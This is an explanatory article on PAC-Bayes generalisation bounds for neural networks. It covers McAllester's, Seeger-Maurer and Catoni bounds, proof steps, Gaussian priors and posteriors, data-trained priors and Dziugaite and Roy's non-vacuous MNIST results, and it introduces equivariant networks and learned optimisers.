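# PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds for equivariant networks, neural networks and learned optimisers

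## What are PAC-Bayes bounds, and what is an equivariant network?

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that gives an upper limit on a randomised predictor's average error rate on unseen data. The limit depends mainly on the predictor's error on the training data and on a measure of how far training has moved the predictor from a starting point fixed in advance. Both can be calculated from the training data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning, and "Bayes" refers to a loose connection with Bayesian statistics.

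An equivariant network is a neural network built so that transforming the input, for example by rotating or shifting it, changes the output in a matching way. This symmetry rules out many functions that an ordinary network of the same size could represent. PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how far training moves a distribution over networks from one chosen before seeing the data, so they can help quantify how much the symmetry improves generalisation.

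### Risk and the generalisation gap

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 600 units to classify MNIST images of handwritten digits as either 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. They used 55,000 images for training and another 10,000 for testing. The network misclassified 0.1% of the training images. This is its empirical risk, the average loss on the training sample, where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its true risk is the expected loss on a new image from the distribution that produced the training images. We can't observe the true risk because we have only samples from that distribution, but the test images give an estimate of 1.8%. The generalisation gap is the true risk minus the empirical risk, so here it is about 1.7 percentage points.

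The test estimate is trustworthy because the test images played no part in choosing the network. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) shows that, for m fresh examples and any small probability δ, the true risk exceeds the test error by at most √(log(1/δ) / (2m)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, that is 1.2 percentage points, and an exact calculation gives a smaller margin. Langford notes that the only assumption that cannot be checked is that the examples come independently from one distribution.

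If a bound uses the training data, every example can serve both to train the predictor and to certify it. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, add that such bounds can suggest new learning algorithms and help explain why existing ones work. For neural networks, however, the best bounds on the true risk are still much weaker than estimates from held-out data, according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026).

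### Why the size of the class is a poor guide

Langford's margin does not apply to the training data, because training uses that data to choose the predictor. Among enough candidates, some will fit the sample by luck. The classical fix is to require a margin that holds for every candidate at once. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) shows that, with M candidates, this changes log(1/δ) to log(M/δ).

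The theorem gives no useful bound for the digit network, which has about 471,000 parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, log M is about 10.4 million, and with 55,000 images the margin is 9.7. The theorem then limits the error rate to roughly 970%. A bound like this is called vacuous because, although true, it exceeds the largest value the loss can take and so excludes nothing.

More refined measures of capacity, such as the VC dimension, do not solve the problem. The VC dimension of a class of predictors (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The resulting margin grows roughly as the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to n, the number of training examples. The best upper bound that Dziugaite and Roy could find on this network's VC dimension was 26 million. A tighter upper bound would not be enough, because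 the VC dimension of a network is typically at least its number of parameters. They remark that even 72 hidden units in the first layer make such bounds vacuous on MNIST. With 784 pixel inputs each, those units have 56,448 weights, which is already more than the number of training images used.

A second experiment in the same paper shows why a finer count would not help either. Dziugaite and Roy trained the same 600-unit architecture on images with random labels. Its training error was still only 0.7%, but its test error was 50.8%, no better than guessing. Any bound that uses only the class of networks, the sample size and the training error must give nearly the same figure for this network as for the one trained on real labels. To be valid for the random labels, that figure must be around one half or more, even though the network trained on real labels has a test error of only 1.8%.

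Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels on the given inputs, has the same problem. It depends on the data, but it is still a worst case over the whole class. Hellström and colleagues judge that such uniform guarantees currently seem too strict for deep networks, though they point to promising attempts to adapt them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls parameter counting a poor proxy for complexity. Wilson's example is a polynomial of order 150, trained with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It can fit pure noise perfectly, yet it fits simple data with a simple curve because the penalty favours low-order terms. On this view, it is much more important to measure which solutions a method prefers than how many it could reach.

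### McAllester's bound

If the candidates form a list, we can express a preference among them by giving each candidate h a probability P(h) before seeing any data, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The term log M then becomes log(1/P(h)), so candidates with higher probability get smaller margins. If all M candidates have equal probability, the term is log M again. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to continuous families, such as all settings of a network's weights, and to predictors chosen at random.

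The version that serves as the baseline here comes from McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, and Beck and Ochs (2026), in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning*, use it as their starting point. For any loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, the following holds for all distributions Q at once:

true risk of Q ≤ empirical risk of Q + √[ (KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ) + log n + 2) / (2n − 1) ]

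Here n is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability, chosen by the user, that the sample is unrepresentative enough for the inequality to fail. The prior P is a probability distribution over predictors, fixed without looking at the data used to compute the bound. The posterior Q is any distribution over predictors chosen after seeing that data. The true or empirical risk of Q is the average of that risk over predictors drawn from Q.

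KL(Q||P) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from P. It is the average, over predictors drawn from Q, of the logarithm of their probability under Q divided by their probability under P. If P is spread evenly over 1,000 predictors and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9. If Q is spread evenly over 100 of them, it is log 10, or 2.3. The divergence is zero when Q equals P and infinite when Q gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under P.

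With 55,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a posterior equal to the prior has a margin of 1.2 percentage points, but its predictors have learned nothing. A divergence of 5,000 gives a margin of about 21 points. When the divergence is near 110,000, twice the sample size, the margin reaches 100 points and the bound is vacuous whatever the training error. The number of parameters affects the margin only through the divergence, which may or may not grow with it.

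Much of the bound's practical value comes from the fact that it holds for all distributions Q at once. Someone can look at the data, try many posteriors and keep the one with the smallest right-hand side, and the inequality still holds for that posterior. Tuning the prior on the same sample, however, would void the guarantee.

In Bayesian statistics, a prior states what one believes before seeing the evidence, and Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior. In PAC-Bayes, neither distribution has to represent anyone's beliefs. McAllester stresses that the guarantee does not depend on the prior being true. A badly chosen prior makes the divergence large and the bound loose, but the bound still holds. The posterior does not have to come from Bayes' rule, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that it often comes from minimising the bound itself. For neural networks, P and Q are commonly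 both normal distributions over the weights, with Q centred near the trained values.

McAllester's bound applies to a stochastic predictor, which draws new weights from Q for each prediction. People usually train a network once and keep the result, and the bound does not directly cover that single network. With a normal prior, shrinking Q to one exact setting of the weights does not help, because the divergence becomes infinite. The bound also does not directly cover a vote among many networks drawn from Q. McAllester expected voting to do better than drawing one network at random, but left proving a better guarantee as an open problem. Wilson, however, considers it a misconception that PAC-Bayes methods apply only to randomised predictors. When the candidates form a list, as they do once a computer stores the weights in finitely many bits, the weighted bound described above covers each of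 them individually.

The field began in the late 1990s. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998 and 1999. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999) offered them as an alternative to the VC dimension. Matthias Seeger and John Langford then found a tighter form, from which many later bounds follow, and Langford and Rich Caruana applied it to networks with two hidden units. Olivier Catoni sharpened the theory in a 2007 monograph. PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks drew wide interest only after 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy computed non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples.

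### Symmetry: groups and orbits

A group is a set of transformations closed under composition and inversion, meaning that the set contains the result of applying any two in succession and the inverse that undoes each one. Rotations of the plane form a group. Rotating by 30 degrees and then by 40 is the same as rotating by 70, and rotating by −70 degrees undoes it. The orbit of an input is the set of everything the transformations turn it into. For a photograph under rotation, the orbit is the photograph at every angle.

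Another example is a point cloud, such as a laser scan of a chair stored as a list of 1,000 points in space. The order of the list doesn't matter, so the group consists of all reorderings, and the orbit of a scan is the set of all orderings of its 1,000 points.

An invariant function gives the same output when its input is transformed, so f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the group. A classifier that answers "cat" at every angle is invariant under rotation, and one that answers "chair" for every ordering of the scan's points is invariant under reordering. An equivariant function transforms its output to match the input, so f(gx) = g f(x). If a network marks which pixels belong to the cat, rotating the photograph should rotate the marked region by the same angle. If a network labels each point of the scan as "leg" or "seat", reordering the points should reorder the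 labels in the same way. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the transformations leave outputs unchanged.

Data can be asymmetric even when the labelling rule is symmetric. Beck and Ochs give the example of a filled cup, which would have the same label upside down but hardly ever appears that way in nature. Much of the earlier theory, including *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020), assumed that every member of an orbit was equally likely to appear. Beck and Ochs drop this assumption.

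They also drop the assumption that the group is compact, which means, roughly, that its transformations stay within bounds. Rotations form a compact group because angles return to their start after a full turn. Reorderings of a finite list also form one because there are finitely many of them. Translations of the plane do not, because a shift can be arbitrarily long. Compactness matters for averaging because a compact group has a uniform probability distribution, called the normalised Haar measure, so one can pick a random rotation without favouring any angle. Translations of the plane have no such distribution, because each unit square of shifts would need the same probability, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1.

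### How to give a network a symmetry

The easiest method is data augmentation. The training program rotates each image at random, keeps its label, and trains an ordinary network on the results. This works even for transformations that do not form a group, but it does not guarantee that the trained function is invariant. Lyle and colleagues found that invariance learned this way can fail on inputs outside the training distribution.

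Averaging a network's outputs over all the transformations guarantees exact symmetry, provided the average is exact. To classify an image, one runs the network on every rotated copy and takes the mean of the outputs. The map that turns any function into an invariant one in this way is called an averaging operator. For an equivariant result, one turns each output back by the matching angle before taking the mean. The amount of computation grows with the number of transformations. There are 1,000! orderings of 1,000 points and infinitely many rotations, so in practice people often average over a random sample and accept an approximation.

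The remaining method constrains the layers, and "equivariant network" usually refers to networks of this type. Each layer is equivariant by design, and a stack of equivariant layers is also equivariant. If the task requires invariance, an invariant layer is added at the end. Convolutional networks are the familiar example. They apply the same small filter at every position, so shifting the image shifts the layer's output. For point clouds, a network can apply the same function to each point and add up the results, since a sum does not depend on order. However, Wilson cites a finding that sampling artefacts break the translation symmetry of real convolutional networks, so much that some trained vision transformers, which have no such constraint, are more translation equivariant.

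### Learned optimisers

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to learned optimisers as well as to predictors that label images. An optimisation algorithm such as gradient descent searches for the minimum of a function step by step, and normally a person sets its step sizes. In a learned optimiser, the step sizes or update rule are instead fitted to a sample of training problems, such as a thousand blurred photographs to be sharpened. Each problem corresponds to a data point in ordinary learning, and the algorithm corresponds to the predictor. If the loss is the error that remains after, say, 50 steps, the true risk is the expected remaining error on a new problem from the same distribution.

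## How is a PAC-Bayes bound proved?

Training chooses the posterior Q using the sample, so a margin calculated for a predictor fixed in advance does not apply to Q. PAC-Bayes proofs solve this problem by bounding an average over Q in terms of an average over the prior P, plus the divergence KL(Q||P). Because P does not depend on the sample, standard probability theory can be used to bound the average over P. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives a short proof of this kind.

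Let R(h) and r(h) be the true and empirical risk of a predictor h, and let R(Q) and r(Q) be those of Q. E_P and E_Q are averages over predictors drawn from P and Q, and E_S is the average over all possible samples S of n examples. exp(x) means e to the power x.

### Changing the measure

The proof starts from an inequality that, according to Alquier, goes back to Kullback for finite sets of predictors and to Donsker and Varadhan in general. For any function f that assigns a number to each predictor, and any distributions P and Q,

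E_Q[f(h)] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln E_P[exp(f(h))]

The proof takes three lines:

E_Q[f(h)] − KL(Q||P) = E_Q[ ln( exp(f(h)) · P(h)/Q(h) ) ]

≤ ln E_Q[ exp(f(h)) · P(h)/Q(h) ]

≤ ln E_P[ exp(f(h)) ]

The top line follows from the definition of the divergence. The middle line follows from Jensen's inequality, because the logarithm is concave and so an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. In the last line, averaging over Q multiplies each term by Q(h), which cancels the division by Q(h). If the divergence is infinite, the inequality holds trivially, as *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes.

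For example, let P be spread evenly over 1,000 predictors, and let f be 10 for one of them and 0 for the rest. If Q puts all its probability on that one predictor, the left side is 10. The right side is the divergence, 6.91, plus the logarithm, 3.14, which comes to 10.05. The two sides differ by only 0.05, and Alquier shows that for any bounded f some choice of Q makes them equal.

Nothing in this step is random. It holds for any sample, so it needs no assumption about where the data came from.

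### The exponential moment for one fixed predictor

The next task is to choose an f that measures how misleading the sample is about a predictor, and to show that exp(f) is small on average. The standard choice is f(h) = n · kl(r(h)||R(h)), where

kl(q||p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities q and p respectively. It is zero when q equals p and grows as q and p move apart.

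A fixed classifier with true risk p behaves like the second coin, since it errs on each new example with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it makes exactly k errors on n examples is at most exp(−n · kl(k/n||p)). For instance, a classifier with a true risk of 10% has a probability of less than 1 in 18 million of making exactly 50 errors on 1,000 examples.

This makes the average of exp(f) easy to limit. Each possible number of errors contributes its probability multiplied by exp(n · kl(k/n||p)), and that product is at most 1. There are n + 1 possible numbers of errors, from 0 to n, so the average is at most n + 1. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, a paper that first appeared in 2004, sharpened this for n ≥ 8 to

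E_S[ exp(n · kl(r(h)||R(h))) ] ≤ 2√n

With 60,000 examples, the limit falls from 60,001 to 490. Maurer also proved that for losses of 0 or 1, the average is at least √n whenever the true risk is strictly between 0 and 1, so this step can't be improved much.

The coin comparison uses two of the theorem's assumptions, that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. If the loss can take values strictly between 0 and 1, Maurer replaces each loss with a coin flip that has the same mean and shows that the replacement can only increase the average. Unbounded losses need a different way to control this average.

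### Why the prior must come first

The limit of 2√n holds for every fixed predictor, so it also holds after averaging over predictors drawn from P:

E_P E_S[ exp(n · kl(r(h)||R(h))) ] ≤ 2√n

The rest of the proof takes these averages in the opposite order, first drawing the sample and then averaging over P for that sample. The order makes no difference if P is the same for every sample. This step therefore uses the assumption that the prior is fixed in advance.

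A memorising classifier shows why the prior must not depend on the sample. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the classifier stores the label of every training image but answers "cat" for every other image. Its empirical risk is 0 and its true risk is one half. Since kl(0||½) = ln 2, the value of exp(f) is 2 to the power n, which for 60,000 examples is far larger than 490. If the prior could be chosen after seeing the sample, it could be concentrated on this classifier, and the posterior could equal it. The divergence would then be zero, and the formula would give a false upper bound of about 0.02% on the error rate of a classifier that is no better than guessing.

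### Markov's inequality, and every posterior at once

For a given sample, let Z be the average of exp(f) over the prior, E_P[exp(n · kl(r(h)||R(h)))]. Swapping the averages shows that the mean of Z over samples is at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity reaches 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, so Z is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. For 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 9,800.

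Putting this into the change-of-measure inequality gives

E_Q[ n · kl(r(h)||R(h)) ] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)

Z depends on the sample and the prior but not on Q. If Z is below the threshold for a given sample, the inequality therefore holds for every Q, with no further chance of failure. The bound thus remains valid for a posterior chosen to minimise it. The classical argument for a finite list of predictors adds up a separate failure probability for each one, so it cannot cover a continuum of network weights.

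Maurer calls Markov's inequality the loosest step in the proof. This looseness has a limited effect because the bound depends on δ only through the logarithm of 1/δ. Reducing δ from 5% to one in a million adds 10.8 to a divergence that may be in the thousands.

### Jensen's inequality and the Seeger-Maurer bound

The inequality so far limits the average of kl(r(h)||R(h)) over individual predictors, but the aim is to compare the average risks r(Q) and R(Q). The function kl is convex in its two arguments taken together, so Jensen's inequality shows that kl(r(Q)||R(Q)) is at most that average. Dividing by n gives the Seeger-Maurer bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q at once,

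kl(r(Q)||R(Q)) ≤ [ KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n

Langford and Seeger's version had n + 1 where Maurer's has 2√n. The inequality limits the risk indirectly, to at most the largest p for which kl(r(Q)||p) does not exceed the right-hand side. No simple formula gives this p, but a computer can find it quickly by bisection. A bound for a single network needs a further argument, such as one based on margins.

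### McAllester's and Catoni's forms

Pinsker's inequality, kl(q||p) ≥ 2(p − q)², turns the Seeger-Maurer bound into an explicit one:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √[ (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ]

This is McAllester's form, with slightly smaller logarithmic terms than the 2003 version. It is easier to read and differentiate than the inequality it is derived from, but it is never tighter.

Other bounds come from a different choice of f. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) proves a general theorem for any convex function that measures the distance between empirical and true risk, using the same Markov, change-of-measure and Jensen steps. Only the exponential moment has to be worked out afresh. Catoni's form, which Alquier quotes from the monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), uses

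f(h) = −n ln(1 − R(h)(1 − exp(−λ/n))) − λ r(h)

where λ is a positive number. For a loss of 0 or 1, the average of exp(−λ r(h)) over samples is exactly (1 − R(h)(1 − exp(−λ/n))) to the power n. The other term in f cancels this, so the exponential moment is 1 and the term ln(2√n) disappears:

R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −(λ/n) r(Q) − (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ] / [ 1 − exp(−λ/n) ]

However, λ must be fixed before seeing the data. Alquier handles this by listing candidate values in advance and dividing δ by their number. For a list of 100 values, this adds only ln 100, or about 4.6, to the divergence.

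For a fixed λ, minimising Catoni's bound amounts to minimising r(Q) + KL(Q||P)/λ. The minimiser is the Gibbs posterior, which weights each predictor in proportion to P(h) exp(−λ r(h)). It is the distribution that gives equality in the change-of-measure step when f(h) = −λ r(h). With λ = 100, each extra percentage point of training error divides a predictor's weight by about 2.7. Computing this posterior exactly is usually infeasible for a neural network, so people search among simpler distributions.

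### A worked example

Suppose a stochastic classifier has an empirical risk of 3% on 60,000 examples, the divergence is 5,000 and δ = 0.05. The term ln(2√n/δ) is 9.2, so the right-hand side of the Seeger-Maurer bound is 5,009.2/60,000, or 0.0835. The table gives the resulting limits on the true risk, and the limits for the same empirical risk with a divergence of zero.

| Form of the bound | KL = 5,000 | KL = 0 |
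|---|---|---|
| McAllester | 23.4% | 3.9% |
| Seeger-Maurer | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| Catoni, λ = n/2 | 23.8% | 3.8% |
| Catoni, λ = 2n | 15.4% | 6.7% |

McAllester's form and the Seeger-Maurer form use the same data, prior and posterior, so the 8-point difference comes entirely from Pinsker's inequality. For an empirical risk of 3% and a true risk of 23.4%, kl is 0.168, twice the permitted maximum of 0.0835. The Seeger-Maurer bound therefore rules out a true risk of 23.4%. McAllester's form allows it because Pinsker's inequality replaces 0.168 with 2 × 0.204², or 0.083, which is just below the maximum.

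The replacement is accurate only for error rates near one half, where the number of errors varies most by chance. For a fixed classifier, the empirical risk varies about three times as much from sample to sample when the true risk is 50% as when it is 3%. McAllester's form allows for the same variation in both cases.

The gap between the two forms matters most when the training error is close to zero, which is common for neural networks. With no training errors and the same divergence, the Seeger-Maurer limit would be 8.0% and McAllester's 20.4%. Dziugaite and Roy point out that the Seeger-Maurer limit is then roughly proportional to the right-hand side of the bound, while the version obtained with Pinsker's inequality is proportional to its square root. If the divergence stayed fixed while the sample grew a hundredfold, the Seeger-Maurer limit would shrink about a hundredfold and McAllester's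 only about tenfold.

A refined version of Pinsker's inequality, kl(q||p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p) for p above q, is stronger than the ordinary one when the true risk p is below 25%. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) gives an explicit bound that follows from it, which yields 22.3% in the example. A simpler rearrangement in Seldin's book yields 26.8%, which is worse than McAllester's form. It is therefore worth solving the Seeger-Maurer inequality numerically when reporting a figure.

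These numbers are close to those Dziugaite and Roy obtained for the network with 600 hidden units. Its stochastic version had an empirical risk of 2.8% on 55,000 images and a divergence of 5,144. Using a slightly older form of the same inequality, they bounded its true risk by 16.1%.

### The price of learning from the data

With a divergence of zero, the Seeger-Maurer limit is 3.3%, which is 0.3 points above the empirical risk. With a divergence of 5,000, it is 12.4 points above, and about 12.1 of those points come from using the sample to choose the posterior. Seldin compares this to a restaurant where customers pay on leaving for the dishes they took. A bound based on the VC dimension is more like a buffet with a fixed entrance fee that depends on everything on offer.

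The comparison holds the empirical risk at 3%, which an uninformed prior would not achieve. Networks with random weights would get about half the answers wrong in a balanced two-class problem. To reach 3% at zero divergence, the prior would have to be trained on other data.

Removing ln(2√n) from the Seeger-Maurer bound would lower the 15.4% limit by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. When *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) examined the shortened inequality, nobody had proved it valid. But the paper does prove that, averaged over samples, no choice of convex function in the general theorem can give a smaller limit than the shortened inequality would. With this sample size and empirical risk, this family of bounds can give a substantially lower limit only if the divergence is smaller.

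### Relaxing the assumptions

Rivasplata and colleagues show that independent data, a bounded loss and a fixed prior are needed in the proof only to control the average of exp(f) over samples and the prior. The change of measure, Markov's inequality and Jensen's inequality work without these assumptions, so the bound is still valid if that average can be controlled in another way.

One example of a prior that depends on the whole training sample reweights a fixed starting distribution in proportion to exp(−γ r(h)), with γ fixed. Replacing one training example changes this prior only slightly, which is enough to bound the average. However, the margin then contains the divergence divided by √n, with no square root over the divergence. With 60,000 examples and a divergence of 5,000, that term alone is about 20, so the bound is useful only for posteriors very close to the prior.

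Sequential data may not be independent, so the proof needs a different assumption. *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* assumes a bound on the exponential moment of each new deviation, given everything observed before it. Dividing the exponential of each deviation by its bound and multiplying the results gives a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never more than its current value. It starts at 1, so its mean never exceeds 1, and the proof uses this bound in place of the 2√n bound for independent examples.

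## How do the choices of prior and posterior decide how tight a bound is?

For neural networks, people usually make both the prior and the posterior normal, or Gaussian, because the divergence then has an exact formula.

### The divergence between two Gaussians

Suppose a network has d weights. The prior has mean w₀ and the same variance v for every weight. The posterior has mean w and a separate variance sᵢ for each weight, and both distributions treat the weights as independent. Dziugaite and Roy used this set-up, for which

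KL(Q||P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2v) + ½ Σᵢ [ sᵢ/v − 1 − ln(sᵢ/v) ]

The first term of the divergence is the squared distance between the two means, divided by twice the prior's variance, v. If v is 0.0025 (a standard deviation of 0.05), moving 1,000 weights by 0.1 each adds 2,000 to the divergence. Moving all 471,000 weights of the 600-unit digit network by 0.01 each adds about 9,400.

The second term compares the variances, and is zero when a weight's posterior variance equals the prior's and positive otherwise. A weight that keeps the prior's mean and variance therefore adds nothing. A weight with half the prior's variance adds only 0.097, but 471,000 such weights add about 45,500. With 55,000 examples, that alone gives McAllester's form a margin of 64 percentage points.

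If v is large, the means can move without raising the bound much, but the posterior then has to be almost as noisy as the prior, and noise in the weights raises the training error. A small v allows precise weights, but moving them raises the bound a lot. The bound is therefore low only if the network still works after random changes to its weights about as large as those the prior makes. Dziugaite and Roy hypothesised that ordinary training finds good solutions only if they are surrounded by a large region of solutions that are nearly as good.

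### Centring the prior at zero or at the initial weights

A network's initial weights are small random values that do not depend on the data, so they are a valid choice for the prior's mean. Dziugaite and Roy found that they give much better bounds than a mean of zero.

Centring the prior at zero can make the bound vacuous before the network has learned anything. The initial weights of the 600-unit network have a standard deviation of about 0.035, so their squares add up to about 590. Dziugaite and Roy's optimisation starts with v = e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025. At that value, a rough calculation gives a divergence of at least 119,000 between a posterior centred at the untrained weights and a prior centred at zero. This is more than twice the number of training examples, so McAllester's form is vacuous. Widening the prior or shrinking unneeded weights would reduce the divergence. If the prior is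 centred at the initial weights instead, the distance between the means starts at zero and grows only as training moves the weights.

Dziugaite and Roy's own explanation concerns symmetries of the weights, not symmetries of the inputs such as rotations. Swapping two hidden units and their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of 600 units has 600! equivalent arrangements. Spreading the posterior evenly over all of them would reduce its divergence from a symmetric prior, such as one centred at zero, by at most ln(600!), or about 3,240. Dziugaite and Roy judged it intractable to exploit so many symmetries. Random initialisation selects one arrangement, and if training seldom switches to another, a prior centred at the initial weights avoids much of the problem.

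### The first non-vacuous bounds for large networks

In their 2017 experiments on the two-class digit task, Dziugaite and Roy trained six networks on the true labels and one on random labels. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples.

They then searched for a posterior with a low bound, starting from a normal distribution centred at the trained weights. At each step, the program added random noise with the current variances to the weights, then computed the perturbed network's training loss plus the margin from McAllester's form. It adjusted the means, the variances and v to reduce this total. The 0-1 loss gives no useful gradient, so the search used the logistic loss, a smooth upper bound on the 0-1 loss. For the true labels, the search took 200,000 steps. The final figures use the 0-1 loss and the tighter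 kl form of the bound.

Langford and Caruana's earlier method for very small networks set each variance separately, by measuring how far that weight could move before the training error rose by, say, one percentage point. In a large network, most individual weights have a negligible effect on the error, so this measurement is little help in choosing the variances. Optimising all the variances together avoids this problem.

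The prior must be fixed before the data are seen, but v can still be adjusted during the search if its candidate values are listed in advance and δ is shared among them. This is called a union bound, and λ in Catoni's bound is handled the same way. Dziugaite and Roy restricted v to the values 0.1 × exp(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and allowed the bound for the jth value a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²), so that the probabilities add up to δ. For v near e⁻⁶, choosing v this way adds only about 12 to the divergence.

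The exact training error of a stochastic network is an average over infinitely many settings of the weights. Dziugaite and Roy estimated it from 150,000 random draws and added a small allowance for the estimation error. Each final bound holds with probability 96.5%.

| Hidden layers | Weights | SGD training error | SGD test error | Stochastic training error | Stochastic test error | KL | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
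| 600 | 471,000 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
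| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 0.7% | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | 135.2% |

The divergence of 5,144 in the first row averages 0.011 per weight. If it came entirely from the variances and every weight contributed equally, each posterior variance would be about a fifth below the prior's. A typical weight therefore stays nearly as random as it was under the prior, yet the network classifies about 97% of the images correctly. The divergence also grows more slowly than the number of weights. A network with two layers of 1,200 units has seven times as many weights as one with two layers of 300, but only 1.5 times the divergence.

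With random labels, the search found no broad region of good solutions. It stopped at a training error of 11.2% with a divergence of more than three times the sample size. Ideally, it would have moved the posterior back to the prior and let the training error rise to about 50%.

For the true labels, the bounds are roughly five to six times the stochastic networks' test errors. The bounds do not apply to the SGD networks, even though the SGD weights lie well inside the region that contains most of the posterior probability.

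### Better predictors can have worse bounds

*Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of choosing the posterior for the same prior. One experiment used all ten digit classes, 60,000 training images and a network with two hidden layers of 600 units. The prior was centred at the random initial weights.

Minimising a PAC-Bayes bound designed for small losses produced a stochastic network with a divergence of about 8,300, a test error of 9.2% and a bound of 31.6%. A second objective, based on Bayesian methods, gave the divergence only a tenth of its usual weight. Test error fell to 2.9%, but the divergence rose to about 41,000 and the bound to 55.2%.

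The posterior with the lowest bound may not be the best predictor. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues observe that the divergence tends to dominate the search for a posterior and keep it close to the prior. When the prior is a random network with a test error of 88%, staying close to it severely limits what the posterior can learn.

### Training the prior on part of the data

A better prior can come from the data itself. As *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) explains, the theorem only requires the prior to be independent of the sample used to compute the bound. One can therefore split n examples into a first part of size m and a second part of size n − m. An ordinary network trained on the first part supplies the prior's mean. The posterior starts there and can train on all n examples. With r₂(Q) as its empirical risk on the second part alone, the bound is

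kl(r₂(Q)||R(Q)) ≤ [ KL(Q||P) + ln(2√(n − m)/δ) ] / (n − m)

If the first part is half of the data, each unit of divergence adds twice as much to the bound, so the divergence must fall by more than half for the bound to improve. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that it fell by a factor of hundreds on MNIST. The table gives their results for the objective designed for small losses. CIFAR-10 is a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of ten kinds of object and animal.

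| Data and network | Data used for the prior | KL ÷ examples in bound | Test error of prior mean | Stochastic test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | None | 0.1383 | 87.9% | 9.2% | 31.6% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 0.0010 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | None | 0.1039 | 94.8% | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 0.0001 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
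| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 0.0053 | 16.9% | 16.7% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 0.0028 | 14.9% | 14.6% | 18.1% |

The 15-layer network has about 13 million weights, so a good bound is possible even with hundreds of times more weights than examples. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that trained priors gave consistently tight bounds on six classification datasets.

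Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues independently obtained similar figures in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020). For the same fully connected MNIST architecture, a prior at the random initial weights gave an average test error of 11.6% and a bound of 30.3%. A prior trained on 70% of the data gave an average test error of 2.2% and a bound of 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, their best stochastic network had an error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%, while ordinary training of the same architecture gave an error of about 16%.

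These experiments also cast doubt on a bound of 2.3% on MNIST, which a 2019 preprint by Omar Rivasplata and two co-authors reported with a prior at the random initial weights. Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce it, even after corresponding with the preprint's authors. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, whose paper builds on the preprint and shares two of its authors, report 31.6% for that architecture and type of prior, close to the 30.3% that Dziugaite and colleagues found.

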